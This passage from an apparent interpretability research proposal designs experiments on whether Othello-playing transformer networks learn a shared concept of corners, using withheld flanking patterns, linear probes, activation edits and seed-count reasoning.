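Complete success would mean that the network scores as high for H8 as it does for A1 on the same games after a half-turn. The lower limit is its score for H8 in positions at the same stage of the game where H8 is empty but illegal. This will not always be zero, since Cao and colleagues found that illegal moves receive 7.1% of the probability by move 58. If H8 received all of that 7.1% in a position with two legal moves, *R* would be 0.14. The illegal positions should include near misses, such as opposing discs on G7, F6, E5 and D4 followed by an empty square. A run counts as a recovery if *R* for H8 is at least half of *R* for A1 and clearly above the lower limit. The experimenter should fix this threshold before training.

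The test should report results separately for each flank length. A diagonal flank of six discs is possible only when the move is to a corner, so even a network with a general rule would have to generalize to it from the other corners or from rows and columns. Flanks of one or two discs also occur in many other places on the board.

A network with local rules should score near the lower limit on the diagonal at H8 but do well at A1 and on H8's edge patterns. A network that relies on stored games should also fail on that diagonal, but the experimenter has to confirm this by checking that copying the next moves from the most similar training games fails too. A network that shares rules among mirror-image squares and a network with a single flanking rule for the whole board should both recover the patterns missing at H8 from what they learned at the other three corners. The experimenter can't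 distinguish these last two networks by recovery at H8 alone.

### Controls at G7 and at all four corners

The first control is to train other networks without the diagonal patterns at a square that is not a corner. G7 suits this well because, like H8, it has only one diagonal long enough for a flank and has three equivalent squares: B2 (its exact twin), B7 and G2. The five patterns on that diagonal, with one to five opposing discs, match the first five at H8. Since players may fill G7 earlier than H8, the comparison should use positions from the same stage of the game.

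If the networks recover the patterns equally well at H8 and G7, they don't treat corners differently when handling flanking. If they recover the patterns at H8 but not at G7, something they learned at the other corners transferred to H8, with no equivalent transfer between ordinary squares. That would be the best evidence for a corner concept that a test of legal moves could provide, but the test should also include an edge square such as H7 as a control, in case the transfer depends only on a square being on the edge.

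The second control withholds the diagonal patterns at all four corners, 24 in total. A network that shares rules only among equivalent squares should then fail, because it never sees these patterns at any corner, but a network with one flanking rule could still learn them from the rest of the board. With no trained corner left for comparison, the standard is the same corner in networks trained on all the patterns.

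### The probe, the edits and the number of seeds

The transfer probe should detect whether the player to move has a diagonal flank at a given square, using no examples from H8. The row-and-column probe of Lee and colleagues can do this with a small change. It gives the square in row *i* and column *j* the score

**u**ᵢᵀ *T* **v**ⱼ,

where *T* is the table that the probe computes from the activations, and **u**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ are the lists for the row and the column. The other squares in row H and column 8 provide both lists for H8, which should have only five or six numbers each. The experimenter then tests the probe on H8, including boards where G7 holds an opposing disc but there is no flank. Unlike the three-corner probe for corner tokens, this one has to give different answers for the same square, so it cannot succeed by recognising H8.

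Repeating the procedure with A1 left out shows whether the probe is suitable. If the probe transfers to A1 but not to H8, the network probably lacks the representation at H8. If it transfers to neither, the test provides no evidence about whether the network has the representation at H8.

The intervention starts from positions where H8 is illegal and opposing discs fill G7, F6, E5 and D4. The experimenter uses the directions from Nanda and colleagues to change E5 to the player's own disc, so that a move at H8 would flank the discs on F6 and G7. H8 should then become as likely as A1 does after the matching edit to D4 in the rotated game. The experimenter must also check with a board probe that the edit did not change the neighbouring squares.

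A second edit tests the shared format more directly. Lee and colleagues also used their probe to change discs in the network's record, and in 1,000 test positions the predicted moves then matched the altered boards almost without error, even after several changes at once. Here the experimenter would assemble a direction for "diagonal flank at H8" from the lists for row H and column 8:

*x*′ = *x* + α*M*⁺(**u**_H ⊗ **v**₈).

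*M* is the linear map from activations to the table *T*, *M*⁺ is its approximate inverse, ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and α sets the strength. If this intervention raises the probability of H8 but random directions of the same length do not, the network uses much the same code for a flank at H8 as at the squares the probe trained on. The intervention would be worth trying even in networks that fail the test on real boards, because the later layers may use a signal that the earlier ones never learned to produce.

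Twenty seeds per condition seems a sensible minimum. In Gray's shorter runs, one in ten found the hidden rule. At that rate, ten runs would all fail 35% of the time, and twenty 12%. If all twenty fail, the true success rate is probably below 14% (with 95% confidence). Five conditions (nothing withheld, one corner, one corner with the games left whole, the G7 control and all four corners) would need 100 networks, each trained on freshly generated games. That is a lot of training, but the networks are small.

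### Whether a network knows that corners are safe

A test of what sets corners apart has to rely on the safety of discs there, so it needs a network whose training depends on who wins. *OLIVAW* (2021) describes an Othello program that learned by playing itself. Its one training run lasted 30 days and about 50,000 games, and its developers found that testing their design choices separately would take too many resources. Most researchers could not repeat such a run for many seeds.

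A method that needs less compute is to train a transformer like Othello-GPT on the move lists of games between strong programs, so that it predicts the winner after every move. The first ten moves of each training game should be random, for variety. The trained model can then play by trying each legal move and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

Rose writes that a corner is generally worth more the earlier a player takes it, because it can protect more of the discs around it. The experiment therefore withholds every game in which H8 fills before the last ten moves. The experimenter has to drop whole games this time because every position is labeled with the final result, so even the opening moves of a game won by taking H8 early would carry evidence of the corner's value. Dropping games distorts the sample, as before. Comparison networks trained with the same number of games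 removed at random would show how much harm the smaller data set does, but not the effect of the distortion.

The test positions have a disc on H8 early in the game. A network with a separate value for each corner should undervalue this disc, because its training data included discs on H8 only when they were worth little. A network with a shared concept of corners should value it about as much as a disc on A1 in the rotated game.

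Equal values might still reflect only a general preference for corners. The experimenter can use H7 to test whether the preference is related to safety. A disc on H7 can never flip if the same player holds H8. If the opponent holds H8, they may be able to flip the disc by playing further along row H. A row-and-column probe for "this disc can still flip", trained on edge squares away from H8, should distinguish these two cases at H7 and G8. The baseline is the same probe on a network trained on random games.

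The intervention changes the owner of H8 in the network's internal representation of an early position. The network's prediction of the winner should shift about as much as it does after the matching edit at A1, and the probe's output for H7 should change from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. Ten seeds would be a reasonable start, but if the test failed on all ten, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

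Even full success would not show whether the network has learned why corners are safe or only that they are, because both kinds of network would behave the same way on an ordinary board. Blocking A1 would distinguish them, because opposing discs could then no longer flank a disc on A2 or B1, which would make it permanent. The move list cannot represent a blocked square, so this test would need an extra token and some fine-tuning on boards with other squares blocked.

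### Reading the results together

The first seven rows are for networks trained on random legal moves, and the last three are for networks trained to predict the winner. "Recovery" means the network treats the withheld diagonal patterns as legal.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| No recovery at H8 or at G7 | Local rules are the likeliest explanation. Training may also have missed a shared rule that the network could have learned. |
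| Equal recovery at H8 and G7, and recovery when all four corners lack the patterns | One flanking rule covers the board. There is no evidence of a concept of a corner. |
| Equal recovery at H8 and G7, but none when all four corners lack the patterns | The network shares rules among mirror-image squares. The corners are one such group among several. |
| Recovery at H8 but not at G7 or H7 | Something carries over between corners in particular. This is the best evidence for a corner concept that flanking can give. |
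| Recovery at G7 but not at H8 | The network shares rules elsewhere but treats corners separately, perhaps because they fill late. |
| Recovery at H8 only when the games are left whole | The network learned from the effects of diagonal moves at H8, not from the other corners. |
| Recovery with some seeds and not others | The network can learn a shared rule, but training does not find it reliably. The conclusion applies to individual runs. |
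| Early H8 valued like A1, and the safety probe and the edit both carry over | The network has a shared concept of a corner as a safe place. |
| Early H8 valued like A1, but no sign of safety at H7 | The network has a shared preference for corners, with no evidence that it depends on safety. |
| Early H8 valued well below A1 | The network learned the value of each corner separately, or the dropped games distorted its training. |
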